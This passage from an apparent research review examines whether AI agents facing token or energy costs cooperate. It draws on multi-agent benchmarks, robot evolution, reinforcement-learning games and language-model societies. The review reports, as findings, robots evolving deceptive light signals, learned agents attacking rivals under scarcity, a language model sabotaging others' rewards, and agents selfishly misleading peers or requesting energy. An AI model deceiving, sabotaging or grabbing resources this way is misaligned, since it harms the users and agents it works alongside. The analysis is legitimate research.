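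They also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that handled the database and an adviser on company policy. Under a token limit based on the single agent's use, the team's success rate averaged 28 percentage points below the single agent's. The team also did worse in the two cases where the rule predicted it would do better. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

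Yang and Shi report a flaw in that team. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the write orders it received exactly as written. A better-designed team might have lost by a smaller margin.

Team design matters a good deal, which is a problem for the idea of unplanned coalitions, because agents that organise themselves would have to find a good structure without an expert. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied software that designs teams automatically. The software's teams did worse than a vote among one model's repeated answers, while costing up to ten times as much. On one dataset they also did worse than teams designed by experts.

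### Where the extra tokens go

Much of the overhead is reading. In Yang and Shi's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, because a model rereads the instructions and the conversation at each step. Every extra agent needs to read some of the same background. Messages between agents add more reading, which grows faster than the team. When every agent reads every other agent's message, a round takes 6 readings with three agents and 90 with ten.

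Discussion can also spread mistakes. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's exam test, the five debaters all settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. An agent that gives up a correct answer to agree with the others removes the disagreement that would have exposed the error.

Agents should gain most from talking when each knows something the others don't, but they may fail to pass it on. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built puzzles in which the shared clues pointed to the wrong candidate and clues divided among five agents pointed to the right one. After debating, the agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing among the four candidates. All five agents mentioned all their private clues in only 6% of the puzzles. A single agent given every clue was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, against 23,604 for the debate. The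 study used a small model, and stronger ones may share more.

A team can also save computation by searching in several directions and catching errors early. In *Multi-agent System for Automatic Discovery of Pareto-optimal Meta-solvers for PDEs* (2026), agents wrote programs to solve equations from physics. One agent proposed programs and another criticised them, and the pair was compared with a single agent that had the same feedback and the same number of repair attempts. On the hardest three-dimensional problem, running the pair's programs took 25 minutes of computation per completed candidate, against 90 for the single agent's. The pair explored several techniques, while the single agent kept to one standard technique. These times exclude the tokens used to write the programs, but a little criticism can clearly save a lot of computation when each failed attempt takes a long time to run.

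Agents can also build on one another's partial results. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes code and a proof that the code is correct. Its agents split the proof into smaller goals and share their progress. Giving more computation to one such team worked better than starting a second copy of it, up to about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked in sequence, this was true only up to about 22 calls.

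Specialisation is a weaker reason to form a team, since one agent can often switch roles. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills performed nearly as well as a team while using significantly fewer tokens. The approach failed when the library held so many similar skills that the agent picked the wrong one.

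In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), web development teams used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, but their total token use kept rising as agents joined. An agent that counted only its own tokens might therefore favour a team of about eight, even if a smaller team would use less energy overall.

### Tokens and electricity

Token counts are only a rough guide to energy use. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) measured three software-repair systems, one with a single agent and two with teams. One of the teams used the fewest tokens of the three but the most energy. A model needs less computation to reread stored text than to process new text or generate output, so the mix of tokens may affect energy use as much as the total does.

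Direct measurements of electricity use mostly agree with the token counts. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) recorded how much electricity a plain model query and systems of one, two and four agents used on five software tasks. Energy use generally rose with system complexity.

Two findings in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) are more favourable to teams. Energy per turn generally grows as a session gets longer, so several agents with short sessions might use less than one agent with a long session. Hardware is also more efficient when it is busy. An agent working step by step used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server, and raising the load from 1 to 16 requests a second made the system 3.2 times as efficient. But agents get the saving from busier hardware whenever they share a machine, even if they work for unrelated users and never communicate.

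There is little other evidence. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a November 2026 review of the field, calls the energy consumption of agentic AI "largely unexplored".

### How much better a team must be

A cheap attempt that usually fails can be more wasteful than an expensive one that works. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore divides all the energy used, including that of failed attempts, by the number of completed tasks. With tokens in place of energy, the measure is

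tokens per completed task = tokens per attempt ÷ success rate.

A team that uses three times the tokens must succeed more than three times as often to come out ahead.

Kim and colleagues score success per 1,000 tokens, and only the ratios between the scores matter here. A single agent scored 67.7 and the orchestrated team 21.5. Their average success rates were almost the same, 46.6% and 46.3%, so the team must have used about 3.1 times as many tokens. At that ratio, if a single agent succeeds more than 32% of the time, the team would need a success rate above 100% to match its success per token.

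That rules out even financial analysis, the teams' best task. The orchestrated team succeeded 1.8 times as often as the single agent, so it used about 1.7 times the tokens for each completed task. Only the team of three agents that worked separately, without communicating, might have saved energy. It used about 1.27 times the single agent's tokens but succeeded 1.57 times as often, so it used about 19% fewer tokens per completed task. If turns are a better guide to energy than tokens, that saving disappears, because this team took 58% more turns. The token estimates for both teams use overheads averaged over all six kinds of task, so the true figures for finance may differ.

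An agent optimising for both task completion and energy efficiency, however, may use more tokens to finish more tasks. In finance, the orchestrated team raised the success rate by 28 percentage points and used extra tokens equal to about 2.1 lone attempts. That trade is worthwhile if a finished task is worth more than about 7.5 times the tokens used in one lone attempt.

The lone agent could also try again. If it could recognise a wrong answer, and each try had an independent 34.9% chance of success, up to three tries would succeed 72% of the time and take 2.1 attempts on average. That would beat the team on both success rate and computation. In practice, repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the success rate would be lower, and many tasks give no clear sign of failure. The case for a team is strongest on tasks where retrying does not help.

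### Agents that trade turns

Qi and colleagues at Harvard built an "economy of minds", in which agents buy the right to act, and it also did well in finance. Each agent had only one of four research tools. After practice, the population averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all four tools and 50.0% for a debate. When Qi and colleagues added a generalist with every tool to the market, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to one copy, while some specialists grew to between five and eight copies.

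Most of the gain seems to have come from a selection process that people designed, rather than from trading. The average fell only to 48.0% without the auction, but it fell to 26.0% when Qi and colleagues stopped replacing bankrupt agents with corrected versions, and to 33.5% when they stopped copying the successful ones. A similar process could be applied to a single agent's instructions.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) tested a different market design, in which auctions decided how much effort to put into each maths problem. The auctions were more accurate than a model instructed to make the same decisions, and used a similar amount of computation. This compares two ways of running a group, so it doesn't show whether one agent would have used less computation than either.

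According to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), Qi and colleagues plan to compare training a stronger model, giving one model more computation per problem, and running a larger group of agents, using the same total computation for each. Their groups have so far had 10 to 17 agents. Su, one of the researchers, hopes to move on to "institutions of minds", in which the agents would propose changes to the market's rules.

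### When saving energy favours a team

On present evidence, an agent trying to save energy does better working alone on most of the tasks that researchers have tested. These include tasks in which each step depends on the last, conversations with a customer, and questions for which one agent can hold all the material. They also include tasks that one agent usually gets right, because there is too little room for improvement to justify the extra computation. Where answers can be counted or checked, an agent that needs more accuracy should generally try several times before it looks for partners.

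A team is more likely to be worth the extra computation when the work splits into parts that need few messages and a lone agent usually fails, as in financial analysis. It can also be worthwhile when criticism prevents failed runs that use a lot of computation, as with the equation solvers, or when there is too much material for one agent to use well. An agent may need a partner with different knowledge or tools, but this helps only if the agents share what they know.

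All these studies measured agents working together on one task. In Seryakov's strongest case, as in the ten-agent example, the saving comes from reusing a finished answer, which needs no discussion. The large amount of computation used in debate is therefore a poor guide to how much agents would need to share results, and the energy argument is stronger for sharing finished answers than for discussing a task as a group.

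## Agents that learn from nothing: simulated evolution, robots and reinforcement learning

Agents that have never read human text can show whether incentives alone are enough to produce cooperation. They start with random or very simple behaviour. Some develop through simulated evolution, in which a computer copies the most successful agents with small random changes and discards the rest. Others use reinforcement learning.

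### How scarcity can protect cooperators

Agents with no memory can't repay a favour or avoid an agent that has cheated them. If they meet at random, cooperators should die out, because an agent that steals ends up with more than one that never does. *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011) showed that cooperators can survive alongside defectors when resources are limited. In the simulation, all agents receive resources from the environment and split into two copies when they have enough. Cooperators do nothing else, but defectors also attack other agents at random, using up a fixed amount of resources to take up to a set maximum from the victim.

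Defectors gain from stealing only if their victims have enough to steal. As defectors multiply, they leave cooperators with less, so the average theft brings in less. Once it brings in less than it uses up, defectors reproduce more slowly than cooperators and their share of the population falls. The cooperators then recover, and defectors gain from stealing again. The population settles where the average theft brings in about as much as it uses up, so neither type has an advantage. In one set of simulations, an attack used up 660 units and could bring in up to 970, and both types survived. When an attack could bring in only 670, cooperators took over.

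In that model, a smaller supply of resources shrank the population but did not change the mix of cooperators and defectors. Requejo and Camacho (2013), in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, therefore held the population size constant. In their model, each agent has either one unit of resources or none. A defector that has a unit attacks random agents and takes the victim's unit if it has one, but each attack has a probability q of using up the defector's own unit. An agent that has one unit and gains another splits in two, and random deaths keep the number of agents constant.

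The outcome depends on q, the probability that an attack uses up the attacker's unit, and on β, the number of attacks that a defector with a unit would make in the time an agent takes to receive one unit from the environment. A high β means that resources are scarce or attacks are frequent. When q is 0.5, cooperators die out if β is below 7.58 and survive alongside defectors if it is higher. For other values of q, the threshold is close to 1/q³. When q is 0.2, for example, cooperators survive only if β is above about 125.

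The model's equations show how the advantage shifts. The figures below are for q = 0.5 and a population of defectors that a few cooperators have just entered.

| β | Defectors that have a unit | Births per unit received, defectors | Births per unit received, cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 7.58 | 24% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.42 |

When β is 2, more than half of the defectors have a unit, so an attack on one of them often succeeds and may produce another defector. When β is 20, nine in ten defectors have nothing to steal, but each attack uses up half a unit on average, so defectors waste most of what they receive. Cooperators lose units to theft but don't waste any on attacks, so their birth rate falls much less.

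A cooperator in this model is only an agent that doesn't steal. Scarcity protects such agents in the model but doesn't lead them to pool their work. Requejo and Camacho also fixed the two strategies in advance, so no agent could switch or invent a third. Scarcity helps cooperators only because stealing uses up resources. If attacks used almost nothing, the threshold would be so high that defectors would nearly always win.

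### When a shared store is worth having

Delay and Piou (2019), in *Mutual aid*, tested the effects of sharing. They placed agents at fixed points on a grid of 10,000 patches, where a resource grew back after each harvest. Agents that were close enough together formed groups with a common store. Members with more than they needed put part of the surplus into the store, and members that ran short drew on it. Delay and Piou ran each simulation with and without these stores. They counted sharing as a success only if members grew larger than they did without it and larger than agents outside the groups, and also became more equal in size.

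Sharing passed all these tests reliably only when the supply rose and fell with the seasons, and then only for evenly spaced agents in populations of 100 or 506, never in populations of 992. A patchy but steady supply was not enough. A store helps with seasonal shortages because it carries resources over from good times to bad. Even spacing helps because it keeps the groups small, whereas in a large group some agents are surrounded by many others and have little left to harvest.

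In these simulations, an agent's position determined whether it belonged to a group, and the agent could not choose. Delay and Piou therefore show when a coalition would benefit its members, but not whether agents would form one.

In a simulation of hunter-gatherers, 300 agents could vary how much food they gave and to whom. In each period, each agent had some chance of finding one unit of food, and it starved if it ended up with less than it needed. Agents that found food could give part of it to agents that had not. Occasionally, agents copied the giving rule of another agent that had starved less often.

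When food was plentiful, almost all agents survived and no rule had an advantage. With moderate scarcity, agents came to keep only what they needed and give away the rest, preferably to other generous agents. When food was hard to find and an agent needed most of a unit to survive, this reciprocity broke down. No rule kept agents alive reliably, and the population kept switching from one rule to another.

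In this model, scarcity encourages sharing only up to a point. That is a problem for Seryakov's argument if computation becomes so scarce that most agents have barely enough for their own tasks. The moderate case was also unusually favourable to giving, because nobody could store food and so the surplus was worth nothing to its owner. An agent that can save unspent compute credit for its next task has more reason to keep it.

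### Robots that help their relatives

The engineer Dario Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller, both in Lausanne, evolved the control programs of small wheeled robots. They and their colleagues ran hundreds of generations in physics simulations. When they loaded the evolved programs into real robots, the robots behaved like the simulated ones.

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an experiment in which groups of ten robots had to push tokens to a white wall. A single robot could push a small token and earned one point. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned one point for every robot in the group. When there were only large tokens, the robots evolved to push them together in all 20 runs. When there were also small tokens, groups of clones mostly pushed large ones, but groups of unrelated robots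 always evolved to specialise in small ones.

A large token earned the group ten points and a small token earned it one. But a robot gained one point for itself from either kind, and small tokens were easier to push. Joint work therefore evolved among unrelated robots only when they could not score alone. As in the ten-agent example, a large gain for the group did not by itself give members a reason to work for it.

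Clones behaved differently because evolution makes a program more common when the robots that carry it score well. Every robot in a group of clones carries the same program, so a program that makes them help each other score becomes more common. In a group of unrelated robots, the same help may spread a competing program.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a rule in 1964. If helping costs the helper c and gives others b, it spreads when

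r × b > c,

where r is the relatedness between them, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on groups of eight robots that collected food. One output of each robot's control program determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 separate populations for each combination.

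Sharing became common when relatedness was greater than c/b and stayed rare when it was lower. At the lowest ratio, sharing gave the other seven robots together a hundred times what the sharer lost. At that ratio, robots with a relatedness of about a quarter shared most of their food, while unrelated robots kept almost all of theirs.

These robots could not remember past encounters, so they had no way to repay a favour or punish a cheat. The same was true in the first phase of *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, where robots lived in pairs. In all ten runs with unrelated partners, robots evolved to help very little, and less often than they would have by accident. Such experiments show that selfish agents don't help strangers when they get nothing in return. The experiments don't test agents that expect to meet again, which can cooperate according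 to game theory.

Kinship made the robots helpful only because evolution kept or dropped each program according to how well all the robots carrying it did. Many AI agents are copies of one model, and a developer would create similar pressure by testing groups of copies together and keeping the version whose groups did best. But if developers keep the version that does best for its own user at the lowest cost, being copies gives the agents no reason to help each other.

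### Signals that became lies

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) had colonies of ten robots search a three-metre square arena that contained food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close. A robot gained a point for each twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for each it spent at the poison. It could also turn on a blue light, which used no energy and had no set meaning. Turning on the light at the food would help others find it, but only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others might be pushed away.

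Some colonies consisted of clones and others of unrelated robots. For each kind, Floreano and colleagues bred the next generation either from the best individual robots or from all the robots in the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations.

Useful signals evolved whenever the robots were clones or the best colonies reproduced as a whole, and these colonies did better than with their lights disabled. When both conditions held, robots came to signal food in 12 of the 20 runs and poison in the other 8. Food signals worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197, but no population in this group switched systems in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response would have disrupted communication.

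In the remaining combination, the robots were unrelated and the best individuals reproduced. This is the closest to agents with different owners and goals of their own. The robots evolved to turn on their lights far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs other robots still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots lit up at random at first, and that there was more blue light near the food because more robots gathered there. Approaching blue light therefore became useful, and lighting up elsewhere then drew competitors away. These colonies did worse than colonies that couldn't signal.

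*Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a review of this field, describes a further obstacle, which is that signals and responses are useless without each other, so evolution may eliminate whichever appears first. In Seryakov's argument, a lone agent that starts sending messages has the same difficulty. If Floreano and colleagues are right about the random lights, the robots overcame this obstacle by accident, because their lights carried information before any robot had a reason to inform or deceive.

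### Fighting over apples and hunting together

Evolution changes a population over generations, while in reinforcement learning each agent changes its own behaviour. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two simple video games. Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of its surroundings.

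In the first game, Gathering, an agent earned one point for each apple it collected, and apples grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival. Firing earned no points itself, but two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples grew back slowly or if removed rivals stayed away longer. When apples grew back very quickly, an agent could not collect them all even on its own, so it had nothing to gain by removing its rival.

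Scarcity therefore led to aggression in Gathering, as it did for GPT-4o in Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, although the Gathering agents had never read about conflict. In Requejo and Camacho's model, scarcity instead helped the peaceful agents. One likely reason is that an attack there used up resources, while an attack in Gathering took only time. In both models, agents could get more only by harvesting or by taking from others, since they had no way to produce more together.

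In the second game, Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues rewarded cooperation. Two agents chased a prey, and when one caught it, every agent within a certain distance earned a reward, which was larger if both were there. The agents hunted together more often when the researchers increased the extra reward or the distance. They learned two ways to do this without instruction. Some met first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

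Agents with larger neural networks fought more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. In each game they got better at the harder skill, which was aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating a chase in Wolfpack. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because firing the beam brings a benefit only later, when the rival is gone and the apples are uncontested.

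### Free messages between selfish agents

Blank-slate agents might avoid conflict if they learned to communicate. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent valued the items differently and did not know the other's values. The pair did best when each item went to the agent that valued it more, which required them to share information about their values.

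The agents could communicate in two ways. They could propose how to divide the items, and a proposal became binding if the other side accepted it. They could also send strings of symbols, which had no meaning at the start and were not binding. Cao and colleagues trained some agents to maximise their own reward and others to maximise the pair's total reward.

Selfish agents learned to negotiate through proposals. With both proposals and symbols, they obtained 87% of the best possible joint value. With only symbols, they obtained 75%, about the same as the 77% without communication. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Agents trained on the joint reward used the symbols well and reached 99%, compared with 95% when they could not communicate.

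This agrees with the theory of cheap talk, but the games were separate and agents had no memory of earlier ones, so a lie could not harm an agent's later dealings. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would give agents more reason to send trustworthy messages.

Later researchers extended the test to games like those of Leibo and colleagues. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), selfish agents again failed to use free messages. Researchers then gave agents an extra reward when their messages affected what other agents did. They measured the effect by silencing an agent and checking whether the others behaved differently. Because the designers rewarded communication directly, it was not spontaneous.

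Most research on learned communication avoids the difficulty by giving agents a common goal. *Emergent Language* (2024), a later survey, found only one study in which agents competed with no common goal. Communication in experiments with shared rewards is weak evidence about agents that optimise only for their own tasks and energy use.

### Agents that took up farming

*Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing that agents will sacrifice something to work for a common resource without being asked. Its agents live on a 30-by-30 grid with three kinds of plant. A wild plant appears at random and gives a fixed reward. A crop can give much more, but a worthless weed crowds it out. The crop and the weed die each winter and leave seeds.

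Agents can move, pick up and put down seeds and water, harvest plants, and protect the area around them. Each agent sees only the cells near it and earns reward from what it harvests, minus a penalty for harvesting. It learns from its own experience, without access to what the others see or earn. No action or reward corresponds to farming. To grow a good crop, an agent has to carry water from a patch in the middle of the map, spread seeds and remove weeds. It earns nothing for this until harvest, and another agent may harvest the crop first.

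In the main experiment, four agents trained for a million episodes, each lasting 1,024 steps, or about 25 simulated years. At first they lived on wild plants, but they gradually learned to clear weeds in summer and to spread seeds and water in winter. They moved around less, and after about 500,000 episodes they got most of their food from the crop.

Foresight is one of four ingredients that Hamon and colleagues identify in this change. Farming developed only when agents gave enough weight to future rewards, because the work comes long before the harvest. In Gathering, foresight made agents more aggressive. It seems to favour any behaviour that is rewarded later, whether growing a crop or removing a rival.

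Agents also farmed only when wild food was scarce. When wild plants grew quickly, agents kept gathering them, although they could have earned more from farming. Hamon and colleagues interpret this as a local optimum, as working alone is in Seryakov's argument. Scarcity helped because it reduced the yield from gathering but not from farming. A general rise in the price of electricity, by contrast, would affect both working alone and sharing.

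The second of the four ingredients is the threat from cheaters, which harvest the crop but leave the work to others. Farming failed to develop in groups of more than about five agents. To see why group size matters, suppose an hour of work uses one unit of energy and adds five units to a harvest that all agents share equally. The agent that does the work gets back 1.25 units in a group of four, more than it used, but only 0.83 in a group of six. The group of six as a whole still gains four units.

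When agents kept their positions from one episode to the next, farming survived in groups of up to about ten, perhaps because agents that stayed near their own plants harvested more of what they had grown. Ten is still far fewer than the thousands or millions of agents in the arguments for an unplanned economy.

The third ingredient, copying, allowed farming in larger groups. Hamon and colleagues changed the rules so that an agent with enough reward gained a copy that behaved the same way, while an agent with too little died. Farming then survived as the population grew to 32, the maximum allowed. Cheaters could gain copies as easily as farmers, but they depended on a crop that others grew, so groups with too many cheaters presumably earned less and stopped growing.

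Hamon and colleagues call this social learning, but no agent watches or imitates another, and the process works more like evolution. The researchers set the levels of reward at which agents multiplied or died, so the remedy for cheating came from them. The agents did not agree on rules, punish cheaters or keep them away from the crop. Relatedness may also have helped, as it did among the robots, because each new agent starts as an exact copy of its parent.

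Finally, farming was hard to reverse. When Hamon and colleagues gradually made wild plants scarce, agents switched to farming, and they kept farming after wild plants became plentiful again. A simpler mathematical model without learning gave a similar result, although its agents returned to gathering if wild food became plentiful enough. If AI agents behaved the same way, a temporary shortage of computing power could lead to cooperation that continued after the shortage ended.

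Farming in these small groups comes close to spontaneous cooperation. Hamon's agents had to combine many ordinary actions, none of which was farming in itself, whereas a robot in the experiment by Waibel and colleagues could share by changing one output of its program. However, the designers of the farming experiment made the crop valuable, put water and seeds within reach and gave agents the actions they needed. The agents also had no way to communicate or pay one another, so the experiment could not show whether they would trade or make agreements.

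It is also unclear how evenly the agents shared the work. To compare groups of different sizes, Hamon and colleagues measured how much the most active agent in each group watered and weeded, so one agent could have done most of the farming while the others mainly harvested.

The agents also needed about half a billion steps to become full farmers. An AI agent that exists for one task can't discover cooperation through that much trial and error. It would need either to have learned the habit in training or to work out the advantages for itself.

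## Language-model agents that pay energy to think

Agents built on language models don't need half a billion steps to discover cooperation, because their training text already describes it. An agent with an energy budget can work out in a few sentences that sharing might help. Several research groups have put such agents into small simulated worlds to test whether they share, and whether the budget affects whether they do.

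In most of these worlds, an agent loses a fixed amount of energy each turn, however long it thinks. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) instead deducts energy for every token an agent writes, which makes it the closest test so far of agents that aim only to finish tasks and save energy.

### A price on every token

The society has five members, each running on a different small open model. The prompt makes staying active their main aim and states what a token costs. Each call to a model uses

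C = 0.015 × T × S^0.5

units of energy, where T is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, and S is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. A call of 1,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 0.015 × 1,000 × 2 = 30 units and a model of size 9 0.015 × 1,000 × 3 = 45 units. Reading is free, although it makes up much of the bill for real teams.

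Agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice exam questions. A correct answer earns 200 units for an easy question, 500 for a medium one and 800 for a hard one, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward.

Each simulated day begins with 12 questions available. Every agent writes a recommendation for every agent, including itself, with a short reason. After reading these recommendations, each agent privately chooses to attempt a question, give energy to another agent, or sit idle for 10 units. Each agent can see its own last ten days and the other agents' energy levels and recent results. An agent that reaches zero energy shuts down and can return only if another agent gives it energy.

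Hansen and colleagues told the agents either to maximise their own individual energy (the selfish goal) or to maximise the total energy of all five (the group goal). Each version of the experiment ran for 30 days and used the same five random draws of questions, so no version had easier questions than another.

### Who gave energy away

No agent in the baseline gave energy away with the selfish goal, but four of the five did with the group goal. Over the five runs, the two larger models received 59 gifts, and no other agent received more than three.

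| Model | Size | Energy used per day, selfish goal | Energy earned per unit used, selfish goal | Days active, selfish goal | Days active, group goal | Share of turns spent giving, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 127 | 1.39 | 30 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 104 | 1.13 | 30 | 30 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 140 | 1.42 | 30 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 330 | 0.55 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
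| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 451 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

The larger models ran out of energy because they wrote more and used more energy per token. By the formula, Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 10,000 tokens a day and Gemma about 4,200. Qwen3.5-9B would have had to get nine in ten medium questions right to cover the 451 units it used each day, while Gemma could cover its use by getting about two in three easy questions right.

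The gifts to Qwen3.5-9B worked against the group goal. A gift moves energy without adding any, so it raises the group's total only if the recipient then earns more than it uses. With the group goal, Qwen3.5-9B earned 36 units for every 100 it used, so reviving it lowered the group's total. The other agents revived it even though they could see its recent results. Gemma, which gave the most, ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs.

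Hansen and colleagues interpret this as willingness to risk deactivation for the group. The agents may also have followed a familiar story in which teammates rescue one another, without checking whether this served the goal. Downes and colleagues suspected something similar of the agents that went bankrupt in their pilot.

In another version of the experiment, every model used the same 0.015 units of energy per token, whatever its size. No agent ran out of energy, and none gave any away, even with the group goal. Energy pressure therefore determined when agents gave, but only agents with the group goal did so, apart from an occasional gift in other versions. An instruction to maximise the group's total is an instruction to cooperate, so most of these gifts do not count as spontaneous.

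The lack of gifts among agents with the selfish goal is weaker evidence against Seryakov's argument than it may seem. Selfish agents might have gained from agreeing to revive one another, but the small models never needed reviving and the large ones would have been poor at returning the favour. Seryakov's case also centres on agents saving energy by pooling their work, which these agents could not do. Each question needs only one answer, and a second agent that gives the same answer takes half the reward, so an agent does best to keep its answers to itself.

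### Whether the talking paid for itself

The designers required every active agent to write advice in a daily discussion unless it was the only one left, but agents could ignore the advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would start talking unprompted. Hansen and colleagues also ran the society without the discussion, so they could test whether talking was worth the energy.

Agents with the selfish goal clashed over a question 12.8 times per run with discussion and 21.0 times without it. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discussion plays a vital role in coordination. Without discussion, the agents also became more cautious, and hard questions fell from 38% to 20% of their attempts.

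Much of the difference in clashes probably arose because a clash takes two active agents, and more agents were active in the runs without discussion, where they had more energy left. Judging by the average number of days each model lasted, those runs had about 1.5 times as many pairs of active agents, and they had 1.6 times as many clashes. The version with the same energy rate for all models offers slightly more evidence that discussion reduced clashes. In that version, all five agents talked and stayed active for the full 30 days, and they clashed 19.2 times.

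Without discussion, Gemma's daily energy use fell by about a third and Qwen3.5-9B's by half. Qwen3-8B stayed active for 27.2 days instead of 14.0, and Qwen3.5-9B for 15.6 instead of 5.2. Four of the five agents also earned more energy per unit used without discussion.

A rough sum shows why. Over the days that the agents were active, the runs with discussion used about 5,400 more units than the same agents would have used at the lower daily rates. Eight avoided clashes could hardly make up for that. Even if each had saved a whole medium reward, which is generous, they would have saved about 4,000 units. (Part of the extra energy went on harder questions, which the agents attempted more often after a discussion.)

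These agents would have done better to stay silent, another example of Seryakov's local minimum. Their communication was also energy-intensive, because five agents that each advise all five produce 25 recommendations a day. Most of these were meant to prevent a problem that a simple convention, such as giving each agent its own part of the list, could have reduced.

When Hansen and colleagues removed the size penalty, each token used half as much energy for the small models and a third as much for Qwen3.5-9B. Yet with the selfish goal, the formula implies that every model's daily token count stayed within about 6% of what it had been. Qwen3.5-9B went from about 10,020 tokens a day to 10,220. This is also surprising, because an agent that weighs the energy used by thinking should think more when each token uses less. Hansen and colleagues do not discuss this result.

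The agents knew how much energy they lost by writing and had instructions to maximise their energy, yet the size of that loss hardly affected how much they wrote. Their training seems to have set the length of their reasoning. Larger models might respond more, but telling an agent in a prompt to save energy evidently does not make it optimise for energy. This matters for whether energy-optimising agents would form coalitions, because most experiments with language models supply the incentives for task completion and energy efficiency only through a prompt.

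### Fewer jobs and a chance to sabotage

To test scarcity, Hansen and colleagues cut the number of questions from 12 to 6 a day. Agents with the selfish goal still gave nothing away. The three small models stayed active and earned more energy than they used. Qwen3-8B's survival time fell from 14.0 days to 9.2, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 5.2 to 7.2, but with only five runs neither change means much. Clashes rose to 17.2 per run.

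With the group goal, Gemma gave slightly less often and Qwen3.5-4B slightly more. Two of the small models earned about 1.3 units for each unit they used, up from about 0.9. They attempted more hard questions and got more of them right. They also used less energy choosing a question, perhaps because a shorter list is easier to think about.

This scarcity was mild, since six questions were enough to give each of the five agents one. But only two were hard questions with a reward of 800, and the agents competed for those.

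In the last version, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to cancel the reward for answering a question. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in all, and only with the selfish goal. Sabotage used up the agent's turn and earned it nothing, so an agent that cares only about its own energy has little reason to try it. Its rarity is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents wished one another well.

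The agents found ways to be selfish that used less energy. With the selfish goal, they more often recommended the same question to several others while choosing a different one for themselves, which would leave the others to split a reward. Some also recommended that the others give them energy. Such a request could make sense with the group goal, since the agent might have found a valuable question, but with the selfish goal it could benefit only the agent that made it.

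The study used only five runs per version and five models that are small by current standards. Many of the averages vary widely from run to run, so the large differences, such as the difference in gifts between goals, are more reliable than the small ones.

### Agents without a goal

Agents may behave differently when nobody tells them what to maximise. In Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, the prompt only explains the rules. They modelled it on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation Axtell helped create, in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Moving one cell uses 2 units of energy, while staying put and sending a message each use 1. Reaching a food source provides 50 units, and producing offspring uses 150. An agent can also give energy to a nearby agent, or kill it and take its energy.

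When food was plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. In one experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced almost as soon as they had enough energy, while others built up a reserve first. Reproducing uses a great deal of energy and does nothing for the parent's survival, so neither of the two incentives explains it. Masumori and Ikegami attribute this behaviour to the models' training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. The reply form also listed "reproduce" among the possible actions at every step, which may have encouraged it.

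Agents also shared when resources were plentiful, but how much they shared depended on the model. Over 1,000 steps in a world with at most 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to attack more when they shared less. GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced often and shared little.

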